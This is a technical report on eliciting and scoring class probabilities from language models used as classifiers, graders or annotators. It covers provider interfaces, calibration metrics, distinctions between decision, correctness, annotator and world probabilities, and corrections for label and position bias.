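# Eliciting probability distributions from language models used as classifiers or annotators

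## Language models as classifiers and how probabilities are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text, so it can classify an item if its prompt asks for a category. The prompt contains the item (a comment, a product listing, another AI system's answer), instructions for judging it, and a list of permitted labels, and the model generates one of the labels. The method is appealing largely because nobody has to train a separate classifier. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists content moderation and automatic evaluation, where one model grades another's output, among the common uses. Researchers also use models as annotators, to label datasets that people would otherwise label by hand.

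Many of these users want a probability for each label as well as the label itself. A conventional classifier computes a score for every class as its last step, so it provides these probabilities without extra work. A language model instead scores pieces of text, and the user has to work out the class probabilities from those scores.

### Tokens, logits and temperature

The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

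pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which divides every logit. The software draws the next token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A temperature above one flattens the distribution, and one below one sharpens it. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

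When there are only two possible labels, the difference between their logits determines their probabilities at a given temperature. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, write the probability of the positive label as σ(z₊ − z₋), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Changing the temperature changes this probability but not which label is more likely. If the positive label's logit is 2 higher, its probability is 0.88 at temperature 1, 0.73 at temperature 2 and 0.98 at temperature 0.5.

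Programming interfaces usually report the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called the log-probability or "logprob". It is zero when the probability is 1 and negative when the probability is lower. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, illustrates this with a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant and the labels "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral". The log-probabilities are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". Exponentiating them gives probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004.

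Post-training and written reasoning make the label probabilities of current models harder to interpret. Post-training is further training on instructions, rated answers and checkable tasks, after a model has learned to predict ordinary text. It changes the model's probabilities as well as its behaviour. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of the label token then depends on that reasoning, which may differ from one run to the next.

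### Why a label alone is often not enough

Suppose a forum uses a language model to label comments "abusive" or "acceptable". The forum deletes a comment automatically if the probability of abuse is above 0.95, sends it to a human moderator if the probability is between 0.30 and 0.95, and leaves it up if the probability is lower. The model labels two comments "abusive", one with a probability of 0.97 and the other with 0.55, so the forum deletes the first and sends the second to a moderator. With only the labels, the forum would have to treat both comments the same way, and it could not adjust the thresholds when moderators run short of time or users complain about wrongful deletions.

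Machine-learning researchers call this arrangement selective prediction. The system leaves low-confidence items unclassified, and the operator balances coverage against errors. Dong describes two versions for developers. One accepts a label only if its probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 90%. The other sends an item to a person when the log-probabilities of the two most likely labels are too close.

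A rule of this kind needs a probability, and there are three common ways to get one. A token estimate uses the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens spelling the labels, so it requires an interface that returns those probabilities. For a sampled estimate, the user asks the model the same question many times and counts how often each label appears. This requires only the labels, but the answers must be able to differ between runs, and the user pays for each run. For a verbalised estimate, the user asks the model to write the probabilities in its answer, which works with any model that returns text.

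Merdjanovska and colleagues compared how much computation the methods use with Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights. The token estimate took no more than the label alone, a simple verbalised confidence took 1.7 times as much, and counting labels over four samples took four times as much.

### What current interfaces reveal

Token probabilities have become harder to get from the leading commercial models. The details below come from providers' online documentation as it stood between August and early December 2026, and providers change these settings often.

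OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its Chat Completions interface, describes everything needed for a token estimate. Users can request the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. They can set the temperature between 0 and 2 and request up to 128 answers at once, which is convenient for a sampled estimate. They can also add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token, which researchers can use to measure probabilities when these are hidden. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an option for log-probabilities in the company's newer Responses interface too.

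However, support depends on the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings from every request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning effort set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot, so token log-probabilities are unavailable for the two models that the guide presents as OpenAI's most capable. The guide does not list the token bias among the settings to remove, but it also does not state that every model supports it, so a careful user would test it first.

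Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log-probabilities and token biases among the settings that the layer ignores, and the log-probability field in its responses is always empty. A ported script that depends on a token bias will therefore run without an error but return labels with no bias applied. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1, and the layer returns only one answer per request, so estimating probabilities by sampling takes one call per label at the default temperature.

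Dong's post of July 2025 announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In August 2026 a developer, J_Kvt, reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the newer models no longer returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply confirmed that this was intended for the 3.X models. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* both state that the service now ignores custom temperature values. Users can still sample repeatedly from these models, but only at the temperature Google has set.

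Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every logit. Some hosting companies also offer the relevant settings. For example, the Weights & Biases request format has fields for log-probabilities and a token bias. Merdjanovska and colleagues conclude that sampling and verbalisation are often the only methods available in practice. They list OpenAI among the services that return no log-probabilities. That doesn't hold for OpenAI models that can run with reasoning switched off, but the conclusion fits most of the strongest commercial models.

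### Calibration and expected calibration error

A probability needs to be checked against events, whatever its origin. The event may be "this comment is abusive" or "the label that the model chose is right". The probability of the second event is usually called confidence.

Predictions are calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the labels given a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is defined only for groups of predictions. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a group is from being calibrated. To compute it, the analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the items.

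Six invented predictions are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Comment | Confidence in the chosen label | Was the label right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.90 | yes | 0.0100 |
| C | 0.85 | yes | 0.0225 |
| D | 0.70 | no | 0.4900 |
| E | 0.60 | yes | 0.1600 |
| F | 0.50 | no | 0.2500 |

With two bins split at a confidence of 0.75, comments A to C have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.10. Comments D to F have an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of one third, a gap of 0.267. Each bin holds half the items, so the ECE is (0.10 + 0.267) / 2, or about 0.183.

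The choice of bins can change the ECE considerably. With a single bin for all six comments, average confidence is 0.75, accuracy is 0.667, and the ECE drops to 0.083, because underconfidence on the first three comments cancels part of the overconfidence on the others. With a separate bin for each comment, the ECE rises to 0.317. Plaud and colleagues cite cancellation within bins and the coarseness of the bins as known weaknesses of the measure. Large datasets reduce the problem but do not remove it, and ECE figures from studies with different bins are not strictly comparable.

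### Brier score, log loss and AUROC

The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The last column of the table adds up to 0.935, and dividing by six gives a Brier score of 0.156. Lower scores are better. With several classes, the usual version adds the squared differences over all the labels. For two labels, that version gives exactly twice the score computed here, so it is worth checking which one a study uses.

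Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, again averaged over the items. For the six comments, it is 0.455. The two measures differ most on confident errors. A wrong label with a confidence of 0.99 has a squared error of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but its log loss is 4.6, and log loss grows without limit as the confidence in a wrong label approaches 1.

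Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance, a report of q has an expected Brier score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest at q = 0.7, so any higher or lower report has a worse expected score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has four correct labels and two wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The correct label has the higher confidence in seven of them (the exception is E against D), so the AUROC is 0.875. A value of 0.5 corresponds to random ordering.

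These measures can disagree sharply, and the simplest case is a forecaster that always states the base rate. Four of the six labels were right, so let every confidence be two thirds:

| Measure | Original confidences | Always two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (two bins; lower is better) | 0.183 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.156 | 0.222 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.455 | 0.637 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.875 | 0.5 |

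The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which comments a person should look at. If 5% of the forum's comments were abusive and the system gave every comment a probability of 0.05, the probabilities would be right on average, but no comment would cross a threshold set above 0.05.

Plaud and colleagues set out the algebra behind this result. The expected value of a proper scoring rule is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement term, which is small when the predictions separate items with different outcomes. The constant forecast has no calibration error, so its whole Brier score of 0.222 is refinement.

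On real data too, ranking methods by ECE alone can favour random confidences over a model's own estimates. Merdjanovska and colleagues included random confidences as a baseline in a comparison averaged over four datasets. The baseline had an ECE of 0.223, better than the token estimate at 0.283, the sampled estimate at 0.296 and a simple verbalised confidence at 0.235. Its AUROC was 0.482, about chance level, while the three real methods scored between 0.573 and 0.661.

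Poor calibration is also the easier fault to fix. In temperature scaling, an analyst finds the temperature that minimises log loss on a set of items with known answers, then applies it to new predictions. For two classes, this multiplies every log-odds value (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) by the same positive factor, so the order of the predictions doesn't change. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct predictions that put the items in the wrong order, and Plaud and colleagues note that any gain in expected log loss comes entirely from better calibration.

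All of these scores need an outcome for each item. Total variation distance instead compares the model's probabilities with another distribution, such as the share of people who chose each label. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. If a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and people chose them in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the differences add up to 0.4 and the distance is 0.2. The two distributions would match if a fifth of the total probability moved from the model's first label to the other two.

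## Four distributions that a class probability can describe

A class probability of 0.8 means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to. When a language model labels text, the probability commonly refers to one of four events.

The decision distribution is how often a given model, with a given prompt and settings, would return each label for an item. It describes the model's behaviour, so rewording the prompt or changing the temperature can change it. The correctness probability is the probability that a chosen label is right by some standard, such as a written guideline or a majority vote. The annotator distribution is the share of human annotators in a specified group who choose each label. The world probability is the chance of an event outside the model, such as a coin landing heads.

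### One comment, four probabilities

Suppose ten of the forum's moderators read a comment and six call it abusive. A language model labels the comment "abusive" in 97 of 100 runs. The same model outputs 80% when prompted for the probability that the comment is abusive under the written guideline. The forum's records show that readers report about 30% of similar comments within a day.

| Quantity | Event | Figure for this comment |
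|---|---|---|
| Decision distribution | The model returns "abusive" on a new run | 97% |
| Correctness probability | "Abusive" is the right label under the guideline | 80% |
| Annotator distribution | A randomly chosen moderator calls the comment abusive | 60% |
| World probability | A reader reports the comment within a day | 30% |

These figures are estimates, some of them rough. The 95% confidence interval for the model's 97 runs out of 100 is about 92% to 99%, but for six moderators out of ten it is 31% to 83%. The 80% is the model's own estimate, and the forum could check the model's calibration only over many comments.

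The four figures do not contradict each other. If the 80% is accurate, a model that always answers "abusive" to comments like this one is right 80% of the time. A model that answers "abusive" in 80% of runs and "acceptable" in the rest is right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Giving nearly the same answer every time is therefore good for labelling, but the frequency of that answer overstates the chance that it is right. The forum automatically deletes comments that score above 0.95, so it would delete this one if it used the decision distribution, but send it to a person if it used the correctness probability or the moderators' share.

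The correctness probability also depends on the standard used to judge the label. If the standard is the majority vote of these ten moderators, "abusive" is certainly correct. If it is the judgment of one of them picked at random, "abusive" has a 60% probability of being correct.

### A bag of 98 red and 99 blue marbles

If a text describes someone blindly drawing a marble from a bag of 98 red and 99 blue ones, the world probability of blue is 99/197, or 50.25%. A model that reads this text answers "blue" every time, which is a mistake for some requests but not others.

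If the user asked the model to choose the likelier colour, the model should answer "blue" on every run. That policy is correct only 50.25% of the time, against 50% for random guessing, but no other policy does better.

If the user asked the model to sample, meaning to simulate the draw, about half of the answers should be "red". The total variation distance between the model's answers and the bag is 0.4975, almost as large as the 0.5025 that always answering "red" would give. Any single "blue" is a valid draw, so the error can be detected only over repeated runs.

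If the user asked for an estimate, the answer should be "50.25%", and "blue" does not answer the question. An analyst might still see that the model's token probability for "blue" is close to 1 and report that as the chance of drawing blue. The analyst would be wrong by almost 50 percentage points, even if the model had followed its prompt exactly.

### Whether token probabilities follow numbers in the text

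The marble example is adapted, with the colours reversed, from *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* by Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024). They assumed that a model's token probabilities should match the odds implied by the text. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

The full experiment used 165,000 colour problems of this kind, 33,600 word problems (such as which species of tree lightning struck) and 4,500 problems about drawing a whole number uniformly from an interval. The researchers tested twelve models, eight with public weights and four from OpenAI. They added up the probabilities of variants such as "red" and "Red", then measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the implied one. This distance reflects how much probability would have to move, and how far, to make the two match,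 so zero means they are identical.

Most of the instruction-tuned models put most of their probability on the permitted answers but divided it badly between them. On the colour problems, GPT-3.5 did best of the models, with a distance of 0.30, while GPT-4o had a distance of 0.40. A fixed rule that gives 70% to the more numerous colour did better, with a distance of 0.15. The same rule also beat every model on the word problems.

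Some of this looks like choosing instead of sampling, since OpenAI's models tended to favour the option with the larger number. But this only partly excuses the tuned models, because the researchers had prompted them to match their outputs to the numbers. Other answers were wrong however the request is read. When the text listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, including those with more white marbles than purple.

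In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) used familiar games of chance in place of explicit counts. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin", then repeated them with words like "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. They collected five answers to each version and read the token probabilities. Every answer was a valid outcome, but the probabilities were far from the true odds. Both models answered "heads" every time, with an average probability of at least 0.998 even for a fair coin. Both always rolled a 4. For a fair die, GPT-4.1 gave that answer a probability of 0.92 and DeepSeek-Chat gave it 0.59, but the correct probability is one sixth.

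Asking for randomness sometimes made the answers less random. DeepSeek's average probability for its chosen playing card rose from 0.6 to 0.994 when the prompt specified a random pick, and the card was always the seven of hearts. Five answers per prompt is a small sample for the more varied scenarios, but enough to show near-certainty about a coin flip. The prompts ask for a simulated outcome, so a best guess would not be a correct response. Both models could state the correct odds in words.

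Newer experiments find the same tendency. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose between two answers at random, with stated probabilities of 70% and 30%. It returned the 70% answer every time. When they swapped the percentages, the model switched to the other answer, so it was using the percentages, but only to identify the more likely answer. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that sampling gets worse as the requested distributions become more complex.

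Models differ more when they write many draws in one answer. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for lists of hundreds of numbers from a stated distribution. Four of them, including GPT-4o, adapted their token probabilities to the target, but the probabilities were still too concentrated. The other four, including Llama-3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, generally put more than 90% of the probability on a single number at each step. When the target was nearly flat, their lists still matched it at least as well as those of the first four, because the favoured number changed as the list grew. A classifier that labels each item in a separate call can't balance its answers this way, because it doesn't see its earlier ones.

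None of these token-level tests covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026, most of which do not return the necessary probabilities.

### The argument that token probabilities have the wrong target

In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that much of this behaviour is not a calibration failure, because users have been comparing two distributions that "were never supposed to coincide". They give four premises and a recommendation.

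*Estimating a distribution and giving the best response are different tasks.* For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, an ideal estimator returns 70% and 30%, while an ideal predictor, scored on accuracy, says "heads" every time. But one system can do both. A conventional classifier computes 70% and 30%, then applies a separate rule that picks the larger, as Wagner and Abend themselves describe. The difference between the tasks therefore counts against token probabilities only if training has shifted the probabilities themselves toward the best response.

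Post-training moves a model's probabilities away from the frequencies in ordinary text. In pretraining, a model minimises log loss on that text, so an ideal model reproduces its frequencies. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to selected helpful responses, which have different frequencies. Reinforcement learning then rewards individual responses, and the expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the best one. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model.

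A calculation with the forum's comment shows how much sharpening can survive the penalty. Suppose the earlier model gives "abusive" a probability of 0.8, which is also the chance that the label is right, and a right label earns a reward of 1. The expected rewards r are then 0.8 for "abusive" and 0.2 for "acceptable". If β is the weight of the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier model), the best new probabilities are

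p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

With β = 0.3, the log-odds of "abusive" rise by 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, from 1.39 to 3.39, which is a probability of 97%, even though the evidence about the comment has not changed.

Measurements support this premise as a description of common practice. Jang and colleagues studied OLMo-2, a model family whose developers released every training stage. The average distance from stated distributions grew from 0.24 in the pretrained model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after three successive stages of post-training. But the effect depends on the reward, and training can also move token probabilities towards a stated distribution, at least in a small model. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model that a coin had a 0.5% chance of heads, and it gave "heads" a token probability of 67.8%, which is a bad prediction as well as a bad estimate.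 After they trained the model with a reward for outcomes that it produced too rarely, the figure fell to 4.1%. Similar training removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on prompts about drawing from an urn and about opinion surveys.

*Different uses call for different distributions.* Wagner and Abend compare the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with a question asking which word most likely follows it. The probability of "are" after the fragment should match how often "are" follows it in text. The probability of "are" as the answer to the question should be close to 1 if "are" is the most frequent continuation. Only the first probability is suitable for estimating how often people write "are" there.

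A class probability can still be informative about something it was not trained to measure. In the comparison by Merdjanovska and colleagues, token estimates ranked correct labels above incorrect ones more often than chance would, and a user with labelled data can recalibrate them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat over-concentrated output as a failure and distinguish four kinds of miscalibration by what the output should match: a distribution stated in the prompt, correctness, the range of valid responses, or the model's own competence. They argue that even if users want a single best answer, the operator needs a reliable confidence estimate to decide when to involve a person. Wagner and Abend could agree and still say that the operator should get that estimate some other way.

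*Text is a biased record of the world.* People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so language models tend to describe bananas as green. Token probabilities match world probabilities only if the writers of the text reported events faithfully. When the outcome is unknown, the model must also estimate the probabilities correctly and give each answer in proportion to its estimate. Biased text can distort a written estimate too, because a model that has learned the wrong frequency of green bananas will probably write down the wrong percentage.

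Wagner and Abend conclude that the model should write the probability in its answer. They call this second-order prediction, which is a verbalised estimate in this report's terms. If the question is "how likely is heads?", "70%" is the accurate answer, and training for accuracy does not push the model towards 100%. In the abstract on the ICML listing, they call second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method". In the May 2026 version, they are more careful and make an exception for a separately trained probability estimator.

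A model may still give poor probabilities when the prompt asks for the right distribution. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that verbalised probabilities are often poorly calibrated. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), eight models averaged 96% accuracy on standard probability exercises but 59% on counterintuitive ones. Training also rewards honest reporting only if it scores the stated number with something like the Brier score. Human raters who prefer confident answers would push the stated number back towards 100%.

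Wagner and Abend reply that such faults lie in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which ordinary post-training can improve, whereas fixing token probabilities would require changing the data or the loss. The experiment by Arabi and colleagues weakens that contrast, because token probabilities improved when they changed the reward. The argument still establishes that nobody should read a token probability as a world probability by default. Experiments are needed to determine which estimate is more accurate for a given task.

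### Calibration against a majority label

The difference between the annotator distribution and the correctness probability also causes a problem when researchers measure calibration. Many datasets record one "gold" label per item, usually the majority vote, and researchers measure calibration against that label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this penalises a classifier for matching the annotator distribution.

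If moderators split 60 to 40 in favour of "abusive" on each of 100 comments, a classifier that reports exactly 60% for each comment has an accuracy of 100%, because its top label always matches the majority. Its average confidence is 60%, so its ECE is 0.40. To reduce the ECE to zero, it would have to report 100% for every comment, which would hide the moderators' disagreement.

The 2022 paper demonstrates the effect on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An oracle that predicted exactly the share of annotators who chose each label had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a conventional text classifier, had a lower, and therefore better, ECE of 0.14, even though its average total variation distance from the human shares was 0.26. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03 but reduced the distance only to 0.22, and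 fewer items had a near-perfect match. The dataset's creators had selected items on which an earlier group of annotators had disagreed, so the effect would be smaller on clearer items.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the two distributions item by item, using total variation distance, the ranking of the classes, and the difference in entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is). Wagner and Abend object that this comparison treats the share of annotators who choose a label as the probability that the label is right. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so 60% confidence in the majority label would be much too low. The objection is sound where a right answer exists and errors are independent, but weaker where people disagree because the text is ambiguous or the question is a matter of taste.

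In the later paper *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) accept that confidence and human variation are both worth measuring, but argue that one distribution cannot express both. An even split between two labels might mean that people disagree or that the model is uncertain. They suggest using the classifier's distribution to represent human variation and estimating the chance of error separately.

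They also point out that dataset designers can choose in advance between descriptive instructions, which encourage annotators to record their own views, and prescriptive instructions, which ask them all to apply one standard. If the forum gave its moderators descriptive instructions, the 6–4 split is the information it wanted. If it told them to apply the written guideline, either at least four of them made a mistake or the guideline does not settle the case.

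## Reading class probabilities from label tokens

A token estimate takes the model's next-token probabilities at the point where the label begins and converts them into class probabilities in three steps.

1. Find the position where the label starts. If the prompt asks for a bare label, this is the first token of the reply. If the reply must begin with "Answer:", it is the token after that.
2. For each class, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell its label, including versions with a capital letter or a leading space.
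3. Divide each sum by the total over all classes.

Suppose the forum asks whether a comment is abusive. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.25, and the remaining 0.15 goes to other text. The two spellings of yes add up to 0.60, and yes and no together add up to 0.85, so the probability of yes is 0.60 / 0.85, or 0.71. A user who looked only at "Yes" would have reported 0.50. *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) applies the same procedure to a model that classifies rows of a table, and looks for label spellings among the model's ten most probable tokens.

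If the model answers immediately and the software samples at temperature 1, the 0.71 gives the decision distribution among replies that start with a label. The other 15% of replies might begin "Definitely abusive" or "I can't tell". If they all eventually give a label, the overall share of yes is between 0.60 and 0.75, and dividing in step 3 means guessing that they split in the same proportion as the rest. At any other temperature, the user has to rescale the token probabilities before adding them.

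### Longer labels and short lists of tokens

Many labels take more than one token. The probability of such a label is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, write this as a sum of logarithms for each wording y after a text x:

S(y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

They then add exp S(y) over all accepted wordings of each answer and divide each sum by the total across answers, as before. If two labels share a first token, as "not abusive" and "not sure" do, that token alone can't distinguish them. If one label is the beginning of another ("hate" and "hateful"), the calculation must also include the token that ends the label, such as a line break.

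Longer labels tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Some researchers therefore divide S(y) by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation. This can change which label ranks first. For example, if "abusive" is one token with a probability of 0.40, and "not abusive" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, or 0.30 together, then the share of "abusive" is 0.40 / 0.70, or 57%. After length normalisation, "not abusive" scores √0.30 = 0.55 and the share of "abusive" drops to 42%, although the model would still write "abusive" more often.

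Length normalisation can help when the task is to pick the best of several long texts. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found that it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues, but lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0% on a set of easy science questions. Zhang and colleagues don't normalise by length because the normalised score is not the probability of an answer.

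An interface that returns only the top few tokens can still be adequate for short labels, because the list bounds the probability of any missing token. If "No" is missing from a list of 20, its probability cannot exceed that of the twentieth token. If that token has a probability of 0.0001 and all four spellings of "No" are missing, the class has a probability of at most 0.0004. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that in tests with GPT-4o, the answer letters were consistently among the 20 tokens returned. Labels of several tokens are harder, because the interface lists alternatives only along the text that the model wrote, so the user sees at most the first token of any other label. One-token codes such as "A" and "B" solve this problem, but models are also biased toward some letters.

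### Probability split across wordings

Holtzman and colleagues described a problem they called surface-form competition. Their example is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that is not an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so it can get less of the remaining probability than "Puddle".

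One correction divides the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a short neutral text such as "the answer is:". This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy science questions. The ratio measures how much the question favours an option, so it is no longer the probability that the model would write that option.

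*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, a 2023 follow-up, points out that competition cannot change the chosen answer if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the forum's example, the outside probability is 0.15 and the gap is 0.35, so competition cannot change the label, even though the probability of 0.71 is not exact.

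When a classification prompt lists the permitted labels, much less probability goes to synonyms, but the results still depend on how the labels are spelled and spaced. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, add up the probabilities of each label with and without a leading space, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) relies on fixed formatting. G-Eval, a method for grading texts with a language model, has a prompt that ends in "Coherence:" with no space after it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found that with this prompt, Qwen3-4B gave the five permitted ratings a total first-token probability of about 0.00001. Adding a space to the front of each rating raised the total to 0.994, but all five ratings then began with the same space token, so a first-token score could not distinguish them.

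### Preferences for particular labels

A model may favour a label whatever the item is. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced a correction called contextual calibration. The user replaces the item with an empty one, such as "N/A", reads the label probabilities, and divides them out:

p_new(y) ∝ p(y | item) / p(y | "N/A")

If the forum's prompt gives yes a probability of 0.60 for "N/A", the comment's 0.71 becomes 0.62.

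The weak point of this correction is its assumption that an empty item should get equal probabilities. *LAMPO* (2024) gives the counterexample of hate-speech detection, where "N/A" is not hateful, so a model that leans towards "non-hate" is right. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar failure on entailment, where two "N/A" texts seem to entail each other simply because they are identical. It proposes using the average over a batch of real items instead. But if only 5% of a forum's comments are abusive, that average reflects how rare abuse is as well as the model's bias, and the correction removes both.

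Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open-weight models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families and still found label preferences, though larger and instruction-tuned versions usually had weaker ones. The models moderately favoured "No" on yes/no questions. Contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the base Llama 3.1 8B model by 7 to 12 points on the yes/no sets but lowered it by 10 to 14 points on most of the four-choice sets. Their own method subtracts each label's average log-probability, estimated on 100 items with equal numbers from each class. It did better on most yes/no sets and left accuracy on four-choice questions roughly unchanged. A correction estimated under one prompt kept at least 80% of its benefit under another in only about one case in ten, so a user who rewords the prompt has to estimate it again.

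Word frequency alone does not explain why a model favours one label over another. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the more frequent word was the favoured label in only 7 of 14 pairs with clearly different frequencies, although it covers a different type of model, which does not write strictly from left to right.

Option letters add a further complication because the letter and the position change together. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on each question once for every rotation of its options. It measured the flip rate (the share of questions whose chosen option changed) and how unevenly those changing answers were spread across the letters. Dividing out an estimated letter preference made the spread more even but removed almost none of the flips. Multiplying each option's probabilities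 under an order and its reverse removed about a third of the flips, partly by settling on the same wrong option both times. Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. A correction that evens out the overall label counts may therefore leave individual items as unstable as before.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias is worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and nearly disappears when models reason before answering. For hosted models that return only text, *GYROval* (2026) concludes that reordering the options is the only remaining remedy. Repeating the test with other symbols is an easy way to check the effect of the labels themselves. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses seven pairs of labels, including letters, numerals and a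 pair of plain shapes.

Whether to correct for a preference for "No" depends on what the forum wants to estimate. The preference is a source of error if the forum wants the correctness probability. But it is part of the decision distribution, because it affects how the model labels comments, so dividing it out would give the distribution of a different classifier from the one the forum uses.

### A first token that does not match the answer

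Many early studies took the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared that letter with the answer in the full reply for six instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the two differed in 51.4% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and in 9.0% for Mixtral. The Llama model's accuracy was 41.0% when scored on the text and 34.9% when scored on the first token. On opinion questions, its mismatch rate exceeded 60%, partly because its replies were often refusals. Asking for a single letter reduced the mismatch for most models but did not eliminate it. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), altered the questions and found that the written answers changed less than the first-token answers, except where the two already agreed.

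Those studies used old models, but Guo and colleagues found a severe version of the problem in newer ones. They asked models how many of 100 readers would answer a multiple-choice question correctly, and allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as replies. The prompt first quoted the question, including its instruction to reply with A, B, C or D, and Qwen3-4B usually began by answering that question instead. On one item it gave "A" almost all the probability, and the five numbers together had about 5 × 10⁻¹². Dividing by that total still produces five plausible-looking probabilities that add up to one. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance.

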